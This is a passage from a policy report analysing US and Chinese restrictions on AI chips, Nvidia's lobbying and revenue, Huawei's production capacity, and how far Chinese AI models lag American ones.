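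The same bill would let "trusted" American companies send chips to most other countries without certain licences, as the GAIN AI Act would have done. In return, a trusted company would have to keep at least half of its total TPP in the United States. A cloud company with 600,000 H200s at home could have up to 600,000 abroad. This is the closest either bill comes to controlling what an American company does with its own chips, and a company could avoid the limit by applying for licences in the normal way. The final defence bill may have changed these terms.

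### Reports on clusters and foreign customers

The Biden administration wanted information about large clusters but did not propose to limit them. An executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to collect reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and on clusters in a single data centre, connected by fast links, that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second. Reaching that speed takes about 50,000 H200s using 8-bit arithmetic, or 100,000 using 16-bit, so only a few companies would have had to report.

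BIS sent a compulsory survey to developers in January 2024 and proposed a permanent system that September. Its notice in the Federal Register would have required quarterly reports on current activities and on plans for the next six months. Companies would have had to disclose:

- where their large clusters were and how much computing power each had
- how they protected their models from theft, and who held the parameters
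- what their safety tests had found, including any help the models could give with biological weapons or cyberattacks

A company that no longer met the criteria would have had to keep filing reports until seven in a row contained nothing new, which would have taken almost two years.

BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President study whether industry can meet the needs of national defence. The bureau argued that the armed forces would come to depend on AI models and had to know whether those models were reliable and secure. The proposal would not have let BIS forbid a cluster or a training run. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (2024), Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation objected to the use of computing thresholds. Such thresholds are easy to check but, like BIS's limits on chips, become less meaningful as algorithms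 improve. BIS had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

Another January 2024 proposal would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer* explains that providers would also have had to report foreign transactions that could let someone train a large model capable of malicious cyber activity. The rule was still a proposal in March 2025, according to *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

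This second plan would have been useful today, because a Chinese company can apparently still rent chips in an American data centre without a BIS licence, and no general rule requires the cloud company to find out who is behind the account. The final defence bill could change this. It would require Commerce to introduce licences for remote access to AI chips, the former official Chris McGuire told Shepardson and Freifeld. If those licences covered American data centres, cloud companies would have to identify their customers to know when a licence was needed.

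### Proposals to license large clusters

Some people want governments to decide who may operate a large cluster. In 2023 Microsoft, which would itself have needed a licence, suggested that the most capable models should run only in licensed data centres that met security standards. It left the threshold to a future regulator.

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California research group that considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival, published a much stricter plan: a draft treaty to be led by the United States and China. Governments would register and monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. The treaty would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ operations, less than a hundredth of what the trillion-parameter model would take.

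A cluster small enough to escape registration could hardly break the ban, because sixteen H200s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. A cluster of 50,000 H200s, just below the reporting threshold in Biden's order, could reach that total in about 14 hours. A high threshold is enough for a government that only wants to know what the leading developers are doing, but preventing a forbidden training run requires a very low one.

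A low threshold costs far more to enforce than a high one. Sixteen H100s cost roughly half a million dollars and fit in two servers, so inspectors would have to deal with universities, hospitals and thousands of ordinary companies. A small developer might spend a large part of its budget on lawyers and inspections, whereas Microsoft could easily afford them. A high threshold avoids most of this, but licensing at any threshold can protect established companies if the regulator is slow to approve newcomers.

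Licensing also gives the state a lot of power over research. An official who can refuse a company a computing cluster for safety reasons could also refuse one because the company had offended the government. Supporters can reply that leaving decisions to a few very large companies concentrates power too. That is a good argument for public oversight, but not necessarily for licensing, because reporting requirements would give the public some of the same protection without letting officials choose who may compete.

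### How China limits purchases of Nvidia chips

China's restrictions apply to the buyers. Regulators rarely publish them, so most of what outsiders know comes from news reports with unnamed sources:

- **August 2025:** Regulators ask companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent why they need Nvidia's H20 instead of Chinese chips.
- **September 2025:** The internet regulator tells ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, which Nvidia had made for the Chinese market.
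- **November 2025:** The government bans foreign AI chips from new data centres that receive state money. It also reportedly bars ByteDance from using Nvidia chips in its new data centres.
- **January 2026:** Customs officers hear that H200s may not enter the country. Later that month Beijing reportedly approves a first batch.
- **July 2026:** Officials tell Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they may buy a limited number of H200s.
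- **September 2026:** Officials signal that they may allow a new Nvidia workstation chip.

The ban on foreign chips in state-funded data centres also affected projects under construction. According to Reuters in November 2025, sites less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed or cancel plans to buy them. Officials would decide case by case on sites that were further along.

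The July offer required each company to state how many chips it wanted and why, and the total might be below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026) reports that this was less than half of what the companies had requested. The Korean article *中, 알리바바·딥시크에 엔비디아 H200 구매 허용 추진* (권, 2026) adds that the companies could use the chips only for training and had to run their finished models on Chinese chips. These accounts all rely on a single report in The Information, so they don't confirm one another.

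If the figure is right, Beijing was stricter than Washington, since BIS had approved 272,000 Nvidia chips for just five Chinese groups by May. The training condition also rules out using the chips to run models, where the H200's extra memory helps most. Like BIS's exemption for recommender systems, the condition would be hard to enforce, because the same chips can do both permitted and prohibited work.

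The latest sign of Beijing's position is from September. Liu reports in *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba* that the government might let some companies buy a new chip for high-end professional computers, because they were struggling to find enough computing power for their chatbots and agents. It is unclear whether Chinese restrictions were part of the reason Nvidia halted H200 shipments in November.

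### Beijing's reasons

The reported motives are support for Chinese chipmakers, fear of dependence on the United States, and security. Support for chipmakers best explains the training condition. Huawei and other Chinese manufacturers need customers, and companies that run their models on Chinese chips have to adapt their software to them, which makes it easier to sell them more of those chips later. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) said Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency.

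Chinese officials had good reason to fear dependence on Nvidia after Washington's reversals over the H20 in 2025, and the evidence was public. That July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the aim was to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology.

Security probably matters too, but it explains the pattern poorly. If officials believed the H200 had a backdoor, they would have little reason to let Alibaba train its most valuable models on it. They might worry more about running models on it, because that involves users' private data. Still, a limit on the total number of chips seems intended more to protect a market than to prevent spying.

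### How the two approaches compare

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Who faces restrictions | Exporters, foreign buyers and data centres abroad | Chinese buyers, above all state-funded data centres |
| Main instrument | Export licences | Purchase approvals, customs checks and conditions on state funding |
| Purchases by domestic companies | No limit | Limits on foreign chips |
| Openness | Published rules, but confidential licences | Mostly private instructions |

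The American measures are meant to keep chips away from a rival, and proposals such as the GAIN AI Act would also have secured supply for American buyers. China wants to secure buyers for its own chipmakers, even if AI developers such as Alibaba and ByteDance have to work with less computing power for a while.

The United States is more open, but not consistently. Anyone can read BIS's January rule and work out whether an H200 qualifies. But the government published no rule for the April 2025 restriction on the H20 or the 15% revenue share. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts most of BIS's decisions from ordinary court review. Chinese companies have even less information, because an official can change a private instruction without announcing it.

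A Chinese company that wants H200s needs permission from both the American and Chinese governments. ByteDance could have an American licence for 75,000 chips and still have to persuade Beijing that it needs them for training. The small number of H200s that reached China in the first half of 2026 is therefore poor evidence of how strict American licensing was.

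## What does the industry argue, and how much has its opposition changed?

Nvidia and the main trade groups argue that export controls deprive American companies of sales, research money and software developers, and that Huawei gains what those companies lose. The argument about Huawei is harder to dismiss than the one about research money, which Nvidia's accounts do little to support. In the year to January 2026, Nvidia's revenue from Chinese customers fell by $5.4 billion while its total revenue rose by $85 billion.

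The industry's opposition was most successful in 2025, when the government dropped the AI Diffusion Rule and let Nvidia sell the H20 and then the H200 to China, and Congress left the GAIN AI Act out of the defence bill. In 2026 the companies could not keep three new export control bills out of the House's final text, though the drafters softened some provisions.

### Nvidia's revenue from China

The figures in this table come from Nvidia's *Segment Information*, part of its annual report:

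| Year to late January | Chinese customers | All customers | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $12.3 billion | $60.9 billion | 20% |
| 2025 | $25.0 billion | $130.5 billion | 19% |
| 2026 | $19.7 billion | $215.9 billion | 9% |

Since late 2025, Nvidia has attributed revenue to China when the direct buyer has its headquarters in China or Hong Kong, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). Its older method, based on billing addresses, gave lower figures for China, such as $17.1 billion instead of $25.0 billion for the year to January 2025. By the older method, China provided $7.1 billion, or 26% of revenue, in the last full year before the controls.

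Sales to China grew under the controls at first, largely because Chinese companies bought the H20. They fell only after Washington restricted that chip in April 2025 and Beijing then discouraged companies from buying it.

Even the $19.7 billion for the latest year overstates the value of the accelerators that reached China. Nvidia sold about $4.6 billion of Hopper-generation data-centre products there in the first quarter of that year and hardly any afterwards. The rest includes gaming cards, networking equipment and probably hardware that went to other countries. Sales to a server maker such as Lenovo, which has its headquarters in Hong Kong and Beijing, would count as Chinese even if Lenovo sold the machines in Germany.

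### Do lost sales mean less research?

Designing a new chip costs about the same however many countries Nvidia sells it in, so each additional market helps to pay for the next generation. Huang estimated in August 2025 that China could be worth $50 billion to Nvidia that year if the company could offer competitive products. In the quarter to April 2026, Nvidia spent 7.7% of its revenue on research and development. At that rate, $50 billion of sales would pay for $3.9 billion of research, about 15% of what the company was spending in a year.

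But the same quarter is also the best evidence against the argument that Nvidia needs Chinese customers to pay for its research. Nvidia shipped no Hopper data-centre products to China in those three months, compared with $4.6 billion worth a year earlier, yet its research spending rose by 58% to $6.3 billion. It also spent $20.2 billion buying back its own shares.

Supply shortages weaken the argument further. For much of this period, customers wanted more chips than Nvidia could deliver, and when supply is that tight, the company can usually sell a chip barred from China elsewhere. Huang said in November 2025 that cloud GPUs were "sold out". Nvidia's commitments to buy from its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter of 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

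The argument is stronger for chips that Nvidia has already built for China, as its losses on the H20 showed. AMD is also much smaller than Nvidia, and it expected the restriction on its MI308 to cost about $1.5 billion of revenue in 2025, around 4% of the year's total. If American demand for AI chips fell sharply, a $50 billion market would matter much more to Nvidia than it does now.

### Do the controls help Huawei?

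Nvidia says its "effective foreclosure" from China has helped competitors build larger customer and developer bases, which they can use to challenge it worldwide. The investment firm Bernstein expects Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market to fall from about 40% in 2025 to 8% by the end of 2026, and Huawei's to reach about 50% (Mills, 2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*).

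The strongest form of this argument applies the research argument to Huawei. An extra billion dollars makes little difference to Nvidia but could make a large one to Huawei, which is still catching up. Huawei also gets feedback from demanding customers such as ByteDance, who might not have tried Huawei's chips if they could have bought Nvidia's.

However, market shares are weak evidence for this. Suppose that out of every 100 AI chips sold in China, Nvidia sells 40, Huawei 30 and other companies 30. If Nvidia leaves and nobody else sells more, Huawei's share rises from 30% to 50%, but it still sells 30 chips and Chinese developers get 40 fewer. Whether the controls have strengthened Huawei depends on how many more chips it makes, and how much better those chips become, because of the controls.

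Beijing's own policy also makes the effect of the American controls hard to isolate. China was promoting self-sufficiency in chips years before the October 2022 controls, and it kept out the H20 and later the H200 when Washington was willing to allow their sale. Nvidia says it can't create a competitive data-centre chip for China that both governments will approve. The American controls probably made Chinese officials more determined to replace Nvidia and better able to persuade reluctant companies to do so. But lifting the controls now would not restore Nvidia's 2022 position in China.

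### Will developers return to Nvidia's software?

Programmers use Nvidia's chips through CUDA, a software platform the company launched in 2006. They have since written a huge number of programs and tools for it, which is one reason customers hesitate to buy other chips.

The industry fears that the controls will undo this advantage. A Chinese company that can't get Nvidia chips has to pay engineers to adapt its programs to Huawei's software. Those engineers find faults and write new tools, which makes switching cheaper for the next company. If Chinese developers then publish free models that run best on Huawei's chips, customers in other countries may have a reason to buy those chips too. Nvidia warns investors that demand for its products could fall if open models run on competitors' platforms.

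Each step of this argument is plausible, but the conclusion that these developers will never return is too strong. Large developers can use several kinds of chip at once. Anthropic, for example, trains its models on chips from Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia. Much AI software is also written in frameworks such as PyTorch, which handle many of the differences between chips and so make it easier both to leave CUDA and to return to it. When Washington opened a route for the H200 after three years of controls, applications to sell Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies reached a total of 3.4 million units.

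The long-term risk to Nvidia is perhaps that Chinese companies will return on terms less favorable to Nvidia. A developer whose programs already run on Huawei's chips can demand a lower price, or buy Nvidia's chips only for training. Beijing has reportedly made training-only use a condition of buying H200s, which would have much the same effect.

### Do the rules favour foreign suppliers?

If only the United States restricts a product, buyers can get it from another country. Nvidia adds that even the possibility of new controls reduces demand, because customers prefer a supplier whose government is less likely to interfere. According to DQIndia, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade group for large technology companies, said the Chip Security Act would push countries that should be "core customers" towards other suppliers.

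There are few such suppliers of the most powerful accelerators outside China. A European rival to Nvidia would also face many of the same restrictions because of the foreign direct product rule. The argument is stronger for chipmaking equipment, where American companies compete directly with Dutch and Japanese ones. The Match Act is meant to deal with this by pressing allies to restrict their own sales, but ITI opposes that bill too.

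The industry's complaint about delays is more convincing. A company building a data centre in an allied country has to order chips, buildings and electricity together, and Nvidia says licensing "may not be resolved before significant business opportunities evaporate". The AI Diffusion Rule would have made the delays much worse. It put most countries, including Poland, Switzerland and Israel, in a middle tier with a general limit of roughly 50,000 H100s per country through 2027. Companies could get more by qualifying for special status.

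It is hard to show how many foreign sales the rules have prevented. Customers headquartered outside the United States provided 42% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to April 2025 and 22% a year later. Sales to them were about $18 billion in both quarters, while sales to American customers rose by about 150%. The lost H20 sales explain part of the fall in the foreign share. But the figures also depend on who buys directly from Nvidia, so the foreign share would also fall if American cloud companies bought more chips themselves instead of through Taiwanese manufacturers.

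The usual proposal for fixing slow licensing is to expand BIS. ITI says that giving the bureau more staff and money would also deal with smuggling better than the Chip Security Act would. The proposal is reasonable, and it would speed up licences for allies without making it easier to sell to China.

### Who is on which side?

Companies' positions mostly match their commercial interests:

| Company or group | Position | Interest |
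|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Wants to sell to China; opposes compulsory tracking | Sales in China and freedom to choose customers |
| AMD | Joined Nvidia's 2026 campaign | A Chinese market for the MI308 and MI325X |
| Semiconductor Industry Association | Opposed the GAIN AI Act and the Chip Security Act | Represents chipmakers, including Nvidia |
| Microsoft and Amazon | Supported the GAIN AI Act | Earlier access to chips and fewer licences for their data centres abroad |
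| Google and Meta | Took no position on the GAIN AI Act | Both buy many accelerators; Google also makes its own |
| Anthropic | Supports the controls and the three 2026 bills | Less computing power for Chinese competitors |

Microsoft publicly supported the GAIN AI Act, and officials in Amazon's cloud division supported it privately, according to Ammon News' *Amazon, Microsoft Back Effort to Curb Nvidia's Exports to China*. Both companies would have benefited from the act's preference for American buyers. investingLive (2025) reported that Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic also liked its exemption from licences for "trusted" companies. Earlier that year, Microsoft had opposed the AI Diffusion Rule, whose limits would have affected its own data centres abroad.

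Server makers such as Dell and Super Micro have mixed interests. They lose sales when the rules block a customer, and they have to carry out many of the checks, which can go badly wrong, as the Super Micro case shows. But clear rules might protect an honest server maker from competitors who check their customers less carefully.

Anthropic has been the controls' most prominent supporter among AI developers. In April 2025 it asked the government to strengthen the AI Diffusion Rule and said smugglers had hidden chips in fake baby bumps and packed chips alongside live lobsters. Nvidia dismissed these stories as "tall tales".

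In September 2026 Anthropic left ITI because the group had asked Congress to remove the three bills from the defence bill, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. ITI, whose members include Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, called its position a "broad consensus". Anthropic has a commercial interest in the bills, since it competes with Chinese developers for customers and with all other buyers for chips. But it was also acting against Nvidia, which had agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in the company.

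### What the companies spent

Nvidia spent little on lobbying until the AI Diffusion Rule. In early 2024 it paid two outside firms $80,000 each for a quarter's work, but in the first quarter of 2025 it spent nearly $1 million, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Spent Nearly A Million Dollars In Just 3 Months*. It spent about $5 million in all of 2025, seven times as much as in 2024. Meta spent $26.3 million in 2025 and Amazon $17.9 million, as *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports.

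In its disclosure for the first quarter of 2026, Nvidia (2026) reported spending $1.29 million on lobbying and listed the Chip Security Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Remote Access Security Act and the coming defence bill among the subjects. Four of its five lobbyists had worked in Congress or the federal government. The total also covers energy, labour and defence issues, so not all of it went towards opposing chip controls.

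Nvidia spent $1.25 million in the following quarter. Anthropic, on the other side of the argument, spent $1.97 million, according to the campaign group Issue One.

CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* gives a much larger figure of nearly $10.5 million. Pritchard (2026), in *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings*, could not find the source of about $3.7 million of this total. CBS also reports that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, helped direct lobbying at the Semiconductor Industry Association, where he has long been a board member. His role suggests that the association's opposition is not independent of Nvidia's.

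These sums are tiny for Nvidia, which takes in $5 million about every six minutes at its latest rate of sales. They also don't capture Huang's personal access to the President, which may have mattered most.

### What the opposition achieved in 2025

Nvidia wanted the government to withdraw the AI Diffusion Rule, and in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce it. The bureau said the rule would have stifled American innovation and downgraded dozens of friendly countries, much as the companies had argued. But Microsoft and several foreign governments also disliked the rule, and the new administration had its own reasons to abandon one of President Biden's policies. Nvidia's lobbying probably helped, though the administration might well have dropped the rule without it.

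The link is stronger for the H20. Nvidia asked to resume sales, and it announced in July, days after Huang met Trump at the White House, that it would get licences. But the talks over rare-earth magnets probably mattered too, and Nvidia had to accept the 15% revenue share.

On 3 December 2025 Huang met Trump and, separately, a group of Republican senators about chip sales. Some senators called the discussion productive, while others, including John Kennedy, remained sceptical, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?*. Five days later Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. CBS News's sources said Teter had spoken with officials, including Lutnick, several times a day. The H200 decision is the easiest of the 2025 decisions to attribute to Nvidia, because few other American companies stood to gain from it. Nvidia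 still didn't get permission to sell Blackwell chips.

The campaign against the GAIN AI Act is the most clearly documented. On 5 September 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) wrote to congressional leaders about its "serious concerns". Three days later ITI (2025) told Congress that the bill was "overly broad" and would put further strain on BIS. Quiver Quantitative lists a disclosure in which Nvidia reported spending $1.46 million in the last quarter and named the amendment that contained the bill.

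The White House also asked members of Congress to oppose the bill, according to Stocktwits' *Nvidia May Have Just Scored Big In DC*, which cited Bloomberg. Negotiators dropped the bill even though Microsoft and Amazon, two of Nvidia's largest customers, had supported it. Nvidia probably could not have defeated it without the White House's help.

### The campaign of 2026

The companies faced broader support for controls in 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act 42 to 2 and the Chip Security Act unanimously. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) reported that both bills and the Match Act would go into the Senate's defence bill. Conservative groups such as American Compass and Heritage Action supported the bills, which made it harder to present them as an attack on Trump's policy.

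Mills, citing Politico, reports that in September Nvidia and AMD asked the White House and senior Commerce officials to get the bills' main restrictions removed or weakened. Huang and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, attended a state dinner for Xi Jinping that month, and Huang was expected at the White House again a week later. The administration's position was less clear than the year before. Semafor listed the White House among the bills' opponents in August, but Axios reported that the White House had given technical help with them.

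The campaign and the consultations before it had some success. Drafters shortened the main period in the AI OVERWATCH Act from two years to 18 months, which ITI still called "an eternity". They also narrowed the Chip Security Act and softened the Match Act. Representative Huizenga credited industry feedback with improving the Chip Security Act, which is direct evidence of influence. For the other two bills, the evidence is mainly that the changes went in the direction the companies wanted.

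### Why the position weakened

By November the companies needed the White House or a committee chairman to block the bills, and the scandal over Huang's affair with a former Megaspeed executive made that much harder. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* described a "bipartisan eruption of anti-Nvidia sentiment" in Congress, with many Republicans signalling support for tighter rules.

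Two other disclosures that month and the next damaged Nvidia's case more directly. BIS's records showed approvals for companies on a Pentagon list, and Huang then had to admit to the Senate that smuggling existed. The industry's most important witness could no longer say that companies' checks on their own customers had worked, which weakened its long-standing argument that companies could be trusted to do the checking.

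Tim Scott, who chaired the hearing, opened it by saying, "Profit will never come before patriotism" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He approved the three bills that week and was the last member of Congress whose approval they needed, according to Faisal (2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

On 7 December Congress released testimony in which Teter said Nvidia had agreed to "non-public" conditions with Chinese regulators to win approval for an important deal (PBS News, *Nvidia and China agreed to ‘non-public’ conditions for key technology, testimony shows*, 2026). The deal was probably Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox, since its accounts mention commitments to China over that acquisition. In September 2025 Chinese regulators provisionally found that Nvidia had broken the terms by selling chips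 in China that it had weakened to comply with American law. The secret promises looked bad in Washington, but the episode also shows that Nvidia can face Chinese and American rules that it can't satisfy at the same time.

The defence bill limited what the White House could do. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said in Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026) that Trump wanted the military spending so much that he would have to sign almost anything attached to it. In 2025 the administration had avoided this problem by getting the GAIN AI Act removed before the final vote.

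Nvidia's success had also made its warnings about lost sales less persuasive. On 17 November Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, 103% more than a year earlier. Licensed sales of Hopper products to China made up about 2% of that. The company forecast $130 billion for the next quarter, assuming no data-centre computing revenue from China.

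## Have the controls slowed AI development in China?

The controls have probably slowed AI development in China, but nobody can say by how much. About 10% of the AI computing power installed since 2022 is in China and 72% is in the United States. The controls explain only part of this difference, because American companies also invest far more and Beijing limits its own companies' chip purchases. Chinese developers say that losing access to chips would delay their models, but by most measurements from 2026, the best Chinese models are only four to eight months behind the best American ones.

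### Why the effect is hard to measure

Nobody can observe how AI in China would have developed without the export controls. Comparing the years before and after the controls began in October 2022 doesn't help much, because OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month and demand for AI chips rose everywhere. A comparison with the United States mixes the effect of the controls with differences in investment and customers.

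The controls also never stopped China from getting AI chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that the accelerators Chinese buyers have legally imported match about 460,000 H100s in 8-bit speed. About 86% of that computing power came from chips that Nvidia and AMD designed to comply with the rules, such as the A800, H800 and H20. China gained more from smuggled chips and chips rented abroad.

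Stockpiles delay the effect further. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory beside an accelerator's processor, in late 2024, just before the United States restricted it, according to Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026). Huawei was still building accelerators with that memory in 2026, so the full effect of the 2024 restriction may not appear until 2027.

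The best evidence of an effect would be a sudden cut in chip supply followed by delayed or weaker Chinese models, with nothing else changing. Smugglers' high resale prices are weaker evidence because they show that the controls make chips scarce, but not that scarcity affects the models. Evidence against an effect would be Chinese developers turning down American chips that both governments let them buy, or catching up while their share of computing power fell.

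### How much computing power does China have?

Estimates of China's share run from 5% to about 14%, mainly because they count different things:

| Estimate | What it counts | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, ownership | Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, without smuggled or rented ones | Just over 5% |
| Epoch AI, location | Where chips have ended up since 2022, from customs and production data | About 10% |
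| ChinaTalk | Legal, smuggled, Chinese-made and rented chips | About 14% |

The ownership figure is from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which also reports that the Chinese share has fallen over time. Epoch AI published the estimate by location in October 2026.

The estimates are more consistent than they seem. ChinaTalk uses a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents, so a Chinese share of 5% would be 1 million. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips would raise that share to about 8%, and also adding the million or so H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk thinks Chinese companies rent abroad would raise it to about 13%.

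ChinaTalk's total is 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Rented chips make up the largest and least certain part. The newsletter started from known projects, such as a ByteDance and Oracle cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor, and then allowed for unreported clusters. A colleague separately estimated how much computing power China's models would need and arrived at almost the same total. ChinaTalk still claims accuracy only within a factor of ten.

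A reader of the article cited a speech in which a Chinese official put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that figure counts 16-bit operations, as Chinese statistics usually do, it equals the computing power of about 1.6 million H100s. ChinaTalk estimates that the chips inside China are equivalent to 1.8 million H100s.

Small mistakes in the world total can matter a lot for China's share. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an error in its handling of Oracle's chips that had inflated the total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, roughly as many as it then attributed to all Chinese companies together. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats counts of Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds, because they cover only verified systems and China publishes little about the rest.

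The difference in computing power might exist even without controls. BOFIT (2026), a research institute of Finland's central bank, cites a Rhodium Group estimate that American companies invested about ten times as much in data centres as Chinese ones in 2025. That would be enough to explain a seven-to-one difference in chips. Chinese developers also have less income to invest. The six leading ones earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, according to Epoch AI.

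But Chinese companies might have invested more if they could have bought Blackwell chips, so the controls may also have caused some of the difference in spending. Tencent nearly tripled its investment in the second quarter of 2026, to 53 billion yuan, which suggests that the largest companies' budgets are not fixed.

### What Huawei can produce

Huawei makes most of China's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that it will produce 1.5 million in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, while Nvidia sells 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Measured by 8-bit speed, its output would equal about 880,000 H100s, compared with about 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei would thus produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, or 6% at the top of Epoch AI's range. The Hudson Institute cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that puts Huawei's production at 1% to 2% of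 the American total.

Some supporters of the controls exaggerate the gap. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* says that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's output by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's. On Epoch AI's figures, a thirteenfold increase would reach half of Nvidia's 2026 output, though that is still far more than anyone expects by 2027.

Sales of American chips could therefore change China's position quickly. If the roughly 880,000 chips that BIS had approved for China by May 2026 were all H200s or MI325Xs, they would provide at least as much computing power as Huawei's whole output for the year.

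Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950DT, performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, about half as many as Nvidia's H100 from 2022. It reads its memory at 4,000 gigabytes per second, slightly faster than the H100, so it compares better with the H100 at running models than at training them. Epoch AI assumes the Ascend costs about $20,000, half as much as Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 offers the same memory bandwidth per dollar but 3.4 times as much arithmetic.

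Huawei makes up for some of the difference by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 of the older Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks. Together, the chips have about 1.6 times the 8-bit speed of a single Nvidia rack with 72 Blackwell chips.

Huawei planned a system of 8,192 chips for late 2026, but it can't give every pair of chips a full-speed connection at that size. Messages between distant chips pass through shared links that can become congested, so programmers have to keep the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips. Huawei hasn't published the measurements that outsiders would need to judge how well this works.

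Epoch AI has also studied a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, using satellite images of its buildings and cooling equipment. The study, *Huawei Horinger*, estimates that the site had the computing power of 81,000 H100s in August 2026, up from 19,000 in June 2025. This is only 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. But if Huawei's chips ran as efficiently as Nvidia's, the site could train the hypothetical trillion-parameter model from the start of this report in about six weeks. The site draws about 2,100 watts for each H100-equivalent, compared with roughly 1,300 for each chip in Nvidia's H100 servers.

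**Manufacturing yield.** A chip plant prints many dies on one wafer, and a single defect can ruin a die. If defects are spread evenly, the share of working dies falls exponentially as the dies get larger:

yield ≈ e^(−defects per square millimetre × die area)

Epoch AI gives the example of a phone chip of 137 square millimetres. If 70% of these chips work, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies made on the same production line would work. Huawei's Ascend 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres, and its 950 has two of about 400. By the same formula, about 18% of the 910C's dies would work and 35% of the 950's. Huawei's actual yields are secret, but these estimates show why it might accept a smaller die.

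Huawei reportedly got many of the 910C's dies from TSMC through a front company. It now depends more on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, which can't buy the most advanced lithography machines because of export controls. SMIC's best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips.

The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits Huawei's output more than anything else. Of the 1.5 million chips in Epoch AI's estimate, only about 240,000 use Chinese-made HBM. Another 750,000 use slower memory, and the rest use stockpiled or smuggled HBM. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei has only Chinese-made HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

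That forecast already assumes that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, expands from 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. As memory becomes less scarce, each chip's low performance will matter more. Under optimistic assumptions, Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, still less than Nvidia's estimated output for 2026.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

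Researchers usually measure the gap between Chinese and American models by finding out when an American model first performed as well as a new Chinese one. In spring 2026 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind, since it performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.

CAISI also concluded that the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* disputes this because independent measurements showed the gap to be roughly constant. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index and finds that Chinese models have been seven months behind on average since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months.

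Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, seemed to change this in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat the best American models in front-end coding tests by the evaluator Arena. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Artificial Analysis ranked K3 above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 but below Claude Fable 5, which had come out in June, so K3 was about a month behind on that ranking.

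The government study *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly weaker than the latest American models at cyber tasks such as developing exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws. In an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire called K3 probably the most capable Chinese model but cited this test to dispute Moonshot's claim that it matched the best American ones.

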